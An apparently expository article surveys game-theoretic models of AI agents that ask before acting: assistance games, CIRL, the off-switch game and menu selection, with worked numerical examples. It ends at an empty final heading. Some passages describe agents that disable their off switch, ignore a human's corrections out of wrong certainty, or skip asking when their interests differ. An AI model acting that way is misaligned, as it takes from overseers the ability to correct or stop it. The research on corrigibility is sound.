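# AI agents that propose a contingent policy over human replies

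## What it means to propose a policy over human replies

A contingent policy is a rule that fixes what an AI agent will do after each reply a human might give it. The agent counts as proposing such a policy if the human knows the rule before she replies. The subject grew out of research on AI assistants that must act for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. Most of its tools come from game theory, with the person and the assistant modeled as two players on the same side.

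Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a full disk, and the agent finds a folder of old videos. It could delete them. It could ask "may I delete these?" and wait. Or it could write that it will delete the videos if the user answers "go ahead", move them to an external drive if she answers "keep a copy", and not touch them if she answers "leave them". This last message takes a few seconds longer to read, but it lets the user choose among three outcomes instead of two, and she knows before replying what the agent will do after each answer.

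If H is the set of possible replies and A is the set of actions open to the agent, a contingent policy is a function π: H → A. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines an assistant's policy this way. The question "may I delete these?" also fits the definition, since "yes" leads to deletion and "no" presumably leads to nothing. It is the smallest useful contingent policy, because an agent that can receive only one reply learns nothing from it and might as well act without asking. But the agent never told the user what "no" would lead to, so she has to guess whether the agent will stop, move the files or ask another question.

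A reply is any signal or action by the human that the agent observes before it acts, not only a typed answer. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot build a shape out of blocks. The human replies by placing a block on top of the stack or beside it, and the robot then places its own block based on where she put hers.

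### The rule, the user's knowledge of it, and the promise to keep it

An agent could follow the three-way rule for the videos without ever sending the message. A user who typed "leave them" would then get what she wanted, but only because the agent happened to read her words as she meant them. Researchers often specify the agent's rule and take for granted that the human knows it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, instead make the human's knowledge of the agent's policy a separate assumption. From it they prove that she can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world, meaning that she can assign the right probabilities to it given what she has observed. A calibrated estimate of which policies the agent might be following is enough for this, so she does not need to be certain of the policy.

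The agent may or may not be bound to follow the rule. A bound agent takes the announced action after each reply, even if another action then looks better. If the agent is not bound, the message about the videos is only a forecast of what it will do.

Some models include both the announcement and the promise. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an agent can act, switch itself off or wait for permission. Waiting "informs" the human of the action the agent would like to take, and if she allows it, the agent performs it "as promised". Many other models have no such message. The human knows the agent's policy because the modeller assumes she does, or because the two players settled everything before play began. This simplification is reasonable for working out which policy is best, but it leaves out telling the user the policy, which any real agent has to do.

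### The assistance game

Researchers judge contingent policies mostly within the assistance game, in which a human and an agent share one payoff that depends on a preference only the human knows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version made of repeated short rounds. In each round, the human observes her preference, θ, and takes an action, h. The agent sees h but not θ, and responds with an action, a. Both then receive the payoff r(h, a; θ).

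The human also has a policy, a function σ from preferences to replies. Together the two policies determine what happens for every preference θ. Their value is the average of r(σ(θ), π(σ(θ)); θ) over the possible values of θ, weighted by the prior, which is the probability of each preference before anyone has acted.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the fuller version that most later work builds on. It adds a state of the world that changes as the players act, a discount on later payoffs, and policies that can depend on everything a player has seen so far. Both players know the prior. They act simultaneously in each step, so the agent can respond only to what the human did in earlier steps. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human move first within each step, so the agent can treat her action as a reply and act on it at once.

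The hidden preference can be almost anything that describes the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that for a coding assistant, it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. In this game, the agent maximises the human's true payoff, not her approval, so it gains nothing from talking her into a "yes" that she will regret.

The disk example can be modeled as a small assistance game. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the videos deleted, to want a copy kept, or to want them left where they are, and that replying does not reduce the payoff. The shared payoffs below are invented for illustration.

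| Agent's action | User wants them gone | User wants a copy kept | User wants them left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| Move to external drive | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the videos without asking earns −3 on average, while moving them without asking, the better guess, earns 1. Asking "may I delete these?" and doing nothing after a "no" also earns 1, because the user who wanted a copy has no way to ask for one. The three-way policy earns 2, the highest possible average, since each kind of user gets the best entry in her column.

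### Best response, equilibrium and optimal policy pair

That figure of 2 depends on the user saying "go ahead" when she wants the videos gone, and likewise for the other two answers. A best response is the policy that earns a player the most, given the other player's policy. The agent's three-way rule and the user's policy of answering this way are best responses to each other.

Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. Optimality is stricter because it requires that no other pair, even one in which both policies differ, earns a higher expected shared payoff.

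When two players share a payoff, every optimal policy pair is an equilibrium. If one player could do better by changing only its own policy, the new pair would earn both players more than the optimal pair, which is impossible. Chu and Halpern (2001) give essentially this argument in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, and add that the players never need to randomise. A random policy earns an average of what fixed policies earn, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

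The argument also shows why commitment matters little until the agent's aims differ from the human's. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that with common interests, the best equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome a player would get by committing to a policy first and letting the other respond.

But an equilibrium need not be optimal. Suppose years of pop-up windows have taught a user that her answers make no difference, so she types "go ahead" to everything. Her reply then carries no information, and the agent's best response is to move the videos whatever she types, for an average of 1. Given that the agent ignores her reply, she has no reason to answer with more care. Neither can improve the result alone, so they stay at half the average they could achieve together.

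*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) has a cleaner example with no hidden preference. Two self-driving taxis must serve one group that wants to go home and another that wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if they split up and 1 if both drive the same way. If each tosses a coin, they average 1.5, and neither taxi can raise that by itself, since the other's coin makes both of its choices worth 1.5. In a variant where each group is large enough to need both taxis, the payoff is 1 if they go together and 0 if they split up. Coin-tossing now averages 0.5, and it is still an equilibrium. So if a human and an agent have reached equilibrium, we know only that neither can do better by changing alone.

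The optimal policy pair is also not always unique. In the disk game, the three phrases matter only as signals, so any one-to-one code between preferences and phrases does equally well. There are six such codes, which give six optimal policy pairs. Five of them conflict with what the phrases mean in English, but the payoffs don't depend on those meanings. If the user follows the code that matches English while the agent follows the one that swaps "go ahead" and "leave them", each is playing its half of an optimal pair, but together they average −1, which is worse than if the agent had never been switched on.

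Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, and Chu and Halpern make the standard assumption that the structure of the game is common knowledge. But a user who knows the whole table above, including the prior, still cannot tell from it which of the six codes the agent is using. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced their model, they wrote that an optimal pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her preference, and that finding one is not the same as solving the game for a real machine and a real person. They left the coordination problem to later work. Announcing the policy is one remedy, provided that the user reads and believes the announcement.

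Finding the optimal pair is also hard. In the disk game each side has 27 possible policies (three choices for each of three cases), so there are 729 pairs. With ten preferences, ten replies and ten actions, there are 10²⁰. Chu and Halpern proved that deciding whether some pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete even for games with only two players who each move once, so no known method stays fast on all such games as they grow.

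### Where the models come from

The assistance game has two starting points. The earlier is the work of Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, whose 2014 journal article, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describes a model they named the hidden-goal Markov decision process. A user picks a goal that the assistant cannot see. The two then take turns, and the assistant may pass when it has nothing useful to offer. Its policy depends on the whole history of what it has seen the user do, since any of her moves may be evidence about the goal. In one of their tests, which was similar to the disk example, a user clicked through folders on a computer to find the right place to open or save a file, and the assistant offered shortcuts to the folder it thought she was heading for. Fern and colleagues had already presented the approach in a 2007 conference paper with the same title. There they called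 their model an assistant POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of a single decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world.

The earlier model has a single decision-maker, the assistant. The user follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, not necessarily a good one, and the assistant plans around it. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player, who chooses her actions with the assistant's response in mind.

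To illustrate the change, they describe a human and a robot that make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Its best policy is to make 90 staples if she made two staples, 90 paperclips if she made two paperclips, and 50 of each if she made one of each.

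When θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. But two staples lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make a mixed batch worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own work and gains her 4.1 on the robot's. Including the robot's output, two staples yield 92(1 − θ) and one of each yields 51, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and, by symmetry, 51/92. A human who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly one half. If all values of θ are equally likely, the better replies raise the average payoff by only about 0.27 on a base of 69, so the example is not evidence of large gains. It does show that the right reply depends on what the agent will do with it, which a model with a fixed human cannot express.

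Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, because it extends a technique for inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. "Assistance game" is now the usual name for the setting, though the older labels are still in use. Other terms vary more between papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the AI a robot, Emmons and colleagues call it an AI assistant, and in Fern and colleagues' papers "the agent" is the human. Chu and Halpern call a pair of policies a joint strategy, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it a team strategy. None of these terms refers specifically to a rule over replies that the human knows before she replies, and such a rule has no standard name.

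## Deciding whether to ask, act or stop

Waiting for a reply takes time and attention, so an agent first has to decide whether the reply is worth it. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduces this decision to one possible action and two possible replies.

### The game move by move

The agent is considering an action a, which is worth U to the human. She knows U. The agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

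- **Act.** The agent does a without giving the human a chance to intervene. Both receive U.
- **Stop.** The agent switches itself off. Both receive 0.
- **Ask.** The agent tells the human that it would like to do a, and waits. If she allows it, the agent does a and both receive U. If she switches the agent off, both receive 0.

Asking is the contingent policy of taking action a if the human allows it and switching off if the human says "stop". With two replies and two outcomes, there are four possible policies. Acting and stopping correspond to the two that ignore the reply. The game leaves out the fourth, which would take action a after a "stop" and switch off after a "go ahead".

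Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define "acting" as bypassing human oversight, which includes disabling the off switch. Under this definition, an email assistant that sends a routine message without checking first makes the same move as a robot that cuts the wire to its own off switch. The payoffs are the same because the human has no say before either action happens, though most users would mind the second far more.

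### What a rational human's reply is worth

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows a when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking then earns U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). Its average over the agent's beliefs is E[max(U, 0)]. Without a reply, the agent has to make the same choice in every case. Acting earns E[U] on average and stopping earns 0, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is the difference:

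Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

Asking beats acting by the losses it avoids, Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], and beats stopping by the benefits it captures, Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. The gain Δ is the smaller of these amounts, so it is positive exactly when the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the agent is sure of the sign, the reply cannot change what it should do, and asking only ties with the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

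Suppose an agent that manages a user's subscriptions is considering cancelling one she has not opened for a year. Cancelling is worth 10 if she has no further use for it and −20 if she still needs it. The agent puts the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. The expected value is 8 − 4 = 4 if it cancels without asking, 0 if it does nothing, and 8 if it asks and cancels only if she agrees. Asking is worth 4 more than cancelling without asking because her "no" prevents an expected loss of 4.

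The same reasoning applies to a very confident agent, but the gain from asking is smaller. If the probability that she still needs the subscription is 0.01, cancelling earns 9.7 and asking earns 9.9.

The gain comes entirely from the link between the reply and U. If a faulty power supply stopped the agent half the time, regardless of what the user wanted, waiting would earn 2, which is worse than cancelling at once. A stop that is independent of U amounts to choosing at random between acting and stopping, which cannot beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this point to distinguish their approach from earlier work that modified an agent's utility function so that the agent would accept being switched off. They write that the earlier method at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

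### What the result rests on

The theorem assumes that the human and the agent share a payoff. If the agent gained something from the cancellation that the user did not, it would lose that gain if she said "no", and it could do better by not asking. A shared payoff also helps little if the agent has the wrong model of her preferences, a problem Carey (2017) raised in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

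The agent also has to be uncertain about those preferences. As it learns more, the gain from asking shrinks, and it reaches zero once the agent is sure of the sign of U. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) observes that this may be fine if the agent has learned the preferences perfectly. But an agent that is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream will not change its mind when she asks for chocolate. It may attribute her request to a bias against admitting that her tastes are plain.

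Finally, the human has to know U and usually answer accordingly. If the agent has seen something she has not, even a rational human can refuse an action that would have helped her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model is also limited because the human's reply is the agent's only source of information about U. An agent with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn U from that source, and then decide for itself.

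### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, and that asking lowers the payoff by c. If cancelling would be good, she allows it with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e) to the average. If cancelling would be bad, she allows it with probability e, which contributes −4e. The average payoff from asking is therefore 8 − 12e − c.

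With c = 0, asking is better than cancelling outright if e is below 1/3. With c = 1, e must be below 1/4. With c = 4, asking has no advantage over cancelling, even if the user never makes mistakes.

Each percentage point of wrong refusals lowers the average by 0.08, twice the 0.04 lost to each percentage point of wrong approvals. If a user approves everything, the agent earns 4, the same as it would have earned without asking. Approval rates alone are not enough to judge how useful a user's replies are. A perfect user would approve 80% of these requests, but asking someone who approved 80% of them at random would earn only 3.2.

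A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, since people probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into their model with a "noisily rational" human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy her decisions are. When β is close to 0 she almost never errs, and when it is very large she is practically tossing a coin. In the subscription example, a user with β = 10 wrongly refuses 27% of the good cancellations and wrongly approves 12% of the bad ones. Asking her earns about 5.4. It stops beating cancellation when β reaches about 19.

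Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, so its average measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U. C is the event that she overrides the agent's best guess. The second term is the loss those overrides would cause if they happened at random, as with the power supply. The first term is the agent's gain from the fact that the overrides are not random.

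Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a much simpler condition for the same model. Asking is optimal exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Doubling the agent's standard deviation therefore makes the range of means for which it should ask four times as wide, while doubling the human's noise halves that range.

Outside that range, an agent that expects the action to be harmful switches itself off, and one that expects it to be beneficial goes ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that going ahead is sometimes right. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what it should do, and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. If the agent is certain about U, asking is optimal only if the human is fully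 rational.

Making an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to ask and wait, but it can also lower the payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a numerical model of a designer who builds an agent for a population of customers. The agent receives a noisy estimate of what its particular customer wants, and the average payoff was highest when the agent gave that estimate its proper weight. Giving it less weight lowered the payoff, because the agent then asked permission for the wrong things. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose among.

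### Dropping the convenient assumptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the normal distribution and the error curve partly to keep the calculations tractable. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) aimed to use neither. They also objected that a human who sometimes acts against her own payoff is not a player in the strict game-theoretic sense.

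Their solution was to treat a human who errs with probability 1 − p as someone who always maximises their own payoff, which is U with probability p and −U with probability 1 − p. Chance decides both U and the human's type before play begins, and the agent observes neither. There are four cases, since the action can be good or bad and the human can be trying to maximise or minimise U.

The agent's best move then depends on five numbers. They are the probability that U is positive (counting zero as positive), the average of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each of those cases. Asking earns

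Pr(U ≥ 0) × Pr(correct | U ≥ 0) × E[U | U ≥ 0] + Pr(U < 0) × Pr(wrong | U < 0) × E[U | U < 0]

In the subscription example with free replies, this is again 8 − 12e. The formula comes from the paper's proof. The theorem as printed has the probability of a correct answer in the second term, which must be a slip. The corollary that compares acting with asking also contains an error. Taken literally, it would imply that cancelling without asking is never better in the example, however often the user errs.

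The five numbers are also sufficient only if the human's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake within each case. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human always refuses the small benefit and always accepts the large one. She is right half the time and the average benefit is 10, so the formula gives asking a value of 5. Its actual value is 9.5, because she makes mistakes only when the benefit is small. The formula therefore understates the value of asking people who are more careful when the stakes are high.

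### When asking has a cost

Freedman and Gleave explicitly treat the agent's request as a plan that depends on how the human replies. In their version of the game, the human can also approve or reject a longer plan, which may contain further questions.

A household robot that asked whether it should shut off before it picked up a mug, rinsed a plate or touched a cushion would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would demand so much attention that she would have little use for it. When replying is a burden on the human, the best agent sometimes acts without asking. If the human never errs and acting is the agent's best guess, the agent should ask only when the expected loss from bad outcomes is greater than the loss from asking. With a possible loss of 20 from a bad outcome and a loss of 0.5 from asking, it should ask only if the probability of the bad outcome is above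 2.5%.

The agent also has to trade off the number of questions it asks against the human's errors in answering them. Freedman and Gleave argue that a long plan with many branches is harder to evaluate than a single action, so the human will make more mistakes about it. The agent can keep the questions easy by asking about one small step at a time, but then the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of steps. This seems plausible, but the best compromise depends on how quickly errors increase with plan length, which they don't measure.

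It is also unclear whether an agent that skips some questions is still corrigible, meaning that it lets humans correct it or shut it down. It is not corrigible by the standard of the off-switch game, because it acts without giving the human a chance to stop it. But Freedman and Gleave note that their robot would still shut off if its owner told it to. The original game has no move in which an agent acts without asking but leaves the off switch working, which is how most people would probably want a household robot to behave.

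### An agent that learns preferences from earlier choices

The models so far take the agent's beliefs about U as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead derive them from what the human has already told the agent. In a signalling game, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. Here the sender is the human, and her message is a list of choices between pairs of options. In one example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter.

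The agent uses this list to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much she values each option and how uncertain each estimate is. The agent then compares a new option, such as an untried recipe, with the one she uses now. It can adopt the new option, do nothing, or defer to her. Her choices are partly random, so she is most likely to pick the worse option when the two are close in value.

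Their results for the four combinations of human and agent, with and without a cost of communication, are as follows.

| Human and cost of replies | Agent certain of her preferences | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs, free replies | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Sometimes errs, free replies | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |
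| Never errs, costly replies | Deferring is never optimal | Optimal if the gain covers the cost |
| Sometimes errs, costly replies | Deferring is never optimal | Optimal if the gain, after errors, covers the cost |

An agent that is certain learns nothing from a reply, so even a tiny penalty for getting one will stop it from deferring to a perfectly rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should not penalise messages to the agent. This advice is sensible but limited, because much of the burden of a reply is the user's time, which no designer can reduce to zero.

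Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, in which the agent learned from 30 noisy choices each time. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Three agents that used different approximations of the full uncertainty made broadly similar decisions, and all of them sometimes deferred. This illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since an agent that discards its uncertainty will behave as if it were certain. They take the result as a reason not to rely on neural networks that give no measure of uncertainty.

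Benavoli and colleagues criticise the earlier model of Wängberg and colleagues because, in that model, a human who errs is trying to minimise her own payoff. This hardly matters when there are two replies, since the wrong one is also the worst, but it would matter a good deal with three or more, because a careless person is more likely to choose the second-best option than the worst.

### Options that the human cannot rank

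Sometimes a person gives inconsistent answers because she has no ranking of the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an employee of an online retailer who handles a complaint about a defective product. She can refund the customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back for inspection. Each option affects both the retailer's cash flow and its compliance with its own returns policy. If one option is better for cash flow and another for compliance, she may be unable to say which she prefers overall.

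If the software forces her to choose anyway, she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes she has a single ranking will mistake this for irrationality and have less reason to defer to her. In the subscription example, an agent that saw her toss a coin would infer an error rate of one half. Because this is well above the limit of one third, the agent would conclude that she isn't worth asking, even if she is competent and the question was badly designed.

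Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the human leave options unranked and having the agent learn several scales of value instead of one. The contingent policy must then include a response to "I can't choose between these". The agent's own decision also becomes harder, because deferring may be better on one scale and worse on another. In their first paper, they could therefore only work out when another move is better overall than deferring. No other move is better if the human never errs, but one always is if she sometimes errs and the agent is certain of her preferences. They expect an agent that must estimate several scales to be more uncertain and therefore to defer more often, but they did not test this.

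In a simpler case, a person has one scale but two options are too close for her to tell apart. She may then select both, and the model assigns deferral a pair of payoffs, one for each option, minus a small penalty for her indecision. Benavoli and colleagues consider two rules for comparing this pair with the other moves. Under the cautious rule, the agent defers only if the lower payoff is at least as good as acting or doing nothing. Under the more permissive rule, it defers if the higher payoff is at least as good. The designer's choice of rule therefore affects how often the agent asks.

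### When there are other players

An agent's payoff may also depend on what other agents do. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents, each of which can take either of two actions or ask the human to choose between them. They call the system corrigible only if it has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both agents ask.

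To find out when this happens, Dable-Heath and colleagues mapped the equilibria by how strongly the agents believe they are in one of two possible games and how likely the human is to decide correctly. If each agent has a best action that does not depend on the other's, a more reliable human makes asking more attractive. If the agents are unsure whether they are in a game of that kind or in one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends entirely on what the other player does, the map still has a region in which both agents ask. But it also has a region, which the researchers call counterintuitive, where an agent asks more often as the human becomes less reliable.

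Another case studied is a program that defends a computer network against an attacker. The program can ask a human, who sees the attacker's move before she answers, so her reply gives information about both the attack and the payoffs. If she is always right, the program asks whenever it has any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs. If she answers at random, asking is no better than acting alone, and if she always picks the worse move, the program never asks.

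Dable-Heath and colleagues then averaged over all pairs of symmetric games in which each side has two actions. In the resulting map, the minimum human reliability that makes asking worthwhile falls almost linearly as the defender becomes less sure which game it is in. With three actions, the relationship is no longer linear, and they expect defenders with more actions to ask less, since an unreliable human gives them less useful information. Because the averages show only the general pattern, a designer setting up a real defender would have to recompute the map from that system's payoffs and from assumptions about the attacker.

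Agrawal and colleagues describe these as two simple special cases. In one, both agents have the same beliefs, and in the other, the attacker does not know that the human exists. Their own model lets agents hold different beliefs, and they ask whether two agents that would each defer if the other were switched off will also defer when both are running. They prove that both will defer if the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but show that this can fail for several other ways of combining the values.

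Their threshold for a noisy human helps explain why. Suppose an agent's action adds only half as much value once another agent has acted, perhaps because their work overlaps. The mean added value halves, but its variance falls to a quarter. The range of beliefs for which the agent should ask is then half as wide as when it works alone. With less at stake, the human makes more mistakes, so an agent that would have waited for her reply may now do better to go ahead without it.

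## Choosing what each reply will lead to

In the off-switch game, "allow" can only lead to the one proposed action, and "stop" can only lead to no action. An agent with many possible actions also has to choose which action each reply should lead to.

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel for a user who is going to a conference by the sea. She is equally likely to want to stay on the beach or next to the conference centre, and the agent doesn't know which. It can book hotel X on the beach, hotel Z next to the centre, or hotel Y halfway between them. The table gives illustrative payoffs.

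| Hotel | User wants the beach | User wants the centre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the agent has to book without asking, its best choice is Y, with an average of 6. If the user can press one of two buttons with no penalty, the agent can book X after the first and Z after the second. She then always gets the hotel she wants, and the average rises to 10.

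### A contingent policy as a menu

A user who knows the agent's policy π knows which action π(h) will follow each reply h. The policy therefore works as a menu of pairs (h, π(h)), from which she picks the pair she prefers. For example, if each button leads the agent to book a different hotel, she chooses a hotel by pressing a button.

Let S be the set of pairs on the menu. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define the value of assistance for a preference θ as the payoff from the best pair in S:

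V_θ(S) = max r(h, a; θ), taken over the pairs (h, a) in S

The agent doesn't know θ, so it compares menus by the average of V_θ(S) over the prior. A menu of X and Z is worth 10 whichever location the user wants. A menu of X and Y is worth 10 if she wants the beach and 6 if she wants the centre, for an average of 8. In the off-switch game, an agent that asks is offering a menu of two entries worth U and 0, so the menu's value is max(U, 0), the same expression as before.

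With this function, there is no need to search for the human's and the agent's policies together. For any menu, the human earns the most by taking the best entry for each preference, so the best menu and this response form an optimal policy pair.

An agent that can choose any of M_A actions for each of M_H human replies has M_A^{M_H} possible policies. Searching over menus therefore reduces the number of candidates from 729 to 27 in the disk example, and from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰ with ten each of preferences, replies and actions.

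A designer could also search over the human's policies and let the agent respond. If the agent knows how the human replies under each preference, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each preference after each reply, then take the action with the highest expected payoff. But this search grows with the number of preferences. With two buttons, three hotels and twenty possible preferences, there are nine agent policies and about a million human policies.

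All this assumes that the human knows the menu and picks its best entry. In their proof, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let any reply missing from the menu lead to an arbitrary action, since a rational human would never give it. A real user might well type something unexpected, so the agent needs a harmless response to it. The human also relies on the agent to choose the menu in her interest, because she cannot pick an option the agent left out.

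### Adding options one at a time

Greedy selection is a shortcut that starts with the best single action and keeps adding whichever option raises the average most. In the hotel example, it starts with Y, which averages 6. Adding either X or Z then raises the average to 8. If there are only two buttons, it stops there, although X and Z together would earn 10. Y is the best hotel to book without asking, but nobody wants it when both of the others are available. With a third button, greedy selection would add the missing hotel and reach 10.

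Two properties of the value function limit how badly greedy selection can do. The function is monotone, meaning that adding an option never lowers a menu's value, because the user can ignore it. It also has diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that an option adds no more value to a larger menu than to a smaller menu contained in it. For example, Hotel Y adds 6 to an empty menu, 3 to a menu with only X, and nothing to a menu with X and Z.

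Diminishing returns follow from the maximum in the definition. For a given preference, a new option adds the difference between its payoff and the best payoff already on the menu, or nothing if that difference is negative. The higher that best payoff is, the less the new option can add. Averaging over preferences doesn't change this.

When replies carry no penalty, a greedily chosen menu of k options has at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the value of the best menu of that size. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, apply this guarantee to questions that a robot asks its operator. The guarantee is 75% for two options and about 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

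To see why, consider the gap between the current menu and the best one. Adding all k options from the best menu would close the gap. By diminishing returns, at least one of those options would close at least 1/k of it by itself. Each greedy step adds the option that helps most, so it leaves at most (k − 1)/k of the gap. After k steps, at most ((k − 1)/k)^k of the original gap is left.

In the hotel example, greedy selection gets 80% of the best average. If Y were worth only slightly more than 5 under each preference, greedy selection would still pick it first and end with an average slightly above 7.5. So with two options, it can't guarantee more than 75% of the best average.

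The guarantee also requires non-negative payoffs, which can make it useless when mistakes do serious harm. In the disk example, the worst payoff was −6 and the best policy averaged 2. Adding 6 to every payoff makes them all non-negative and raises the best average to 8. Greedy selection with three replies then guarantees an average of about 5.6, which is −0.4 on the original scale and worse than leaving the disk alone.

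A designer can fix this by reserving one reply for doing nothing. Every menu is then worth at least 0, and the guarantee applies to what the other replies add. In the disk example, greedy selection of two more replies is guaranteed an average of at least 1.5, which is 75% of the best possible. It actually finds the optimal policy, first adding the option to move the videos and then the option to delete them.

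### When a reply is itself an action

Pressing a button has almost no consequences of its own, but other replies do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues include the human's action h in the payoff r(h, a; θ), so her action can both add to the payoff directly and give the agent information about what she wants. In the paperclip example, each menu entry included the human's own two items as well as the robot's output.

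Suppose the hotel agent will book X if the user stays silent until a deadline and Z if she types a reply, and that typing lowers her payoff by c. The half of users who want the centre have to type, so the average payoff is 10 − c/2, which is better than booking Y for everyone as long as c is below 8. If 80% of users want the beach instead, booking X after silence lowers the average payoff by 0.2c, while booking Z after silence lowers it by 0.8c. The agent should therefore usually assign the easiest reply to the most common preference.

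With free buttons, the agent only has to decide which actions to offer, but when replies have consequences, it must also decide which reply leads to which action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list every possible (reply, action) pair and allow any selection with at most one pair per reply. This kind of constraint, which sorts items into groups and limits how many can be chosen from each, is called a partition matroid.

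Greedy selection is less reliable under this constraint. Suppose hotel Y is full, and the user replies by booking either a morning or an evening flight. Hotel X closes its reception early, so it is useless to someone arriving in the evening. Only the following pairs have any reward.

- Morning flight and hotel X: 10 if she wants the beach.
- Morning flight and hotel Z: 10.2 if she wants the centre, because early arrivals get a free lunch.
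- Evening flight and hotel Z: 10 if she wants the centre.

The best policy books hotel X after a morning flight and hotel Z after an evening one, for an average of 10. Greedy selection starts by pairing the morning flight with hotel Z, because that pair has the highest average of any single pair, 5.1. The morning reply then already leads to Z, and the evening reply cannot help a user who wants the beach, so the average stays at 5.1, about half that of the best policy.

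Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different method, which guarantees 1 − 1/e even when replies have consequences. They first allow fractional policies, which can split a reply among several actions, such as half X and half Z after a morning flight. They then maximise an optimistic estimate of the payoff. This is easy because the estimate is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a lower peak. Finally, they use a random procedure to turn the fractions into one action for each reply.

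The 63% comes from this last step. Suppose that only one action suits a certain user, and that each of ten replies gives it a share of one tenth. In the optimistic estimate, these shares add up to one, so she is certain to get the action. If the procedure picks an action for each reply independently, the probability that none of the ten leads to the right one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so she gets it about 65% of the time. As the number of replies grows and each share shrinks, this figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

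Ananthakrishnan and colleagues handle payoffs other than 0 and 1 by breaking each payoff into steps. For a user who wants the beach, a menu in the original hotel example is worth 6 if it includes X or Y, and another 4 if it includes X. Each step is all or nothing, so the same argument applies to it. They prove the guarantee for the harder case where the human and the assistant learn their policies over repeated rounds.

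### Why no fast method can promise more

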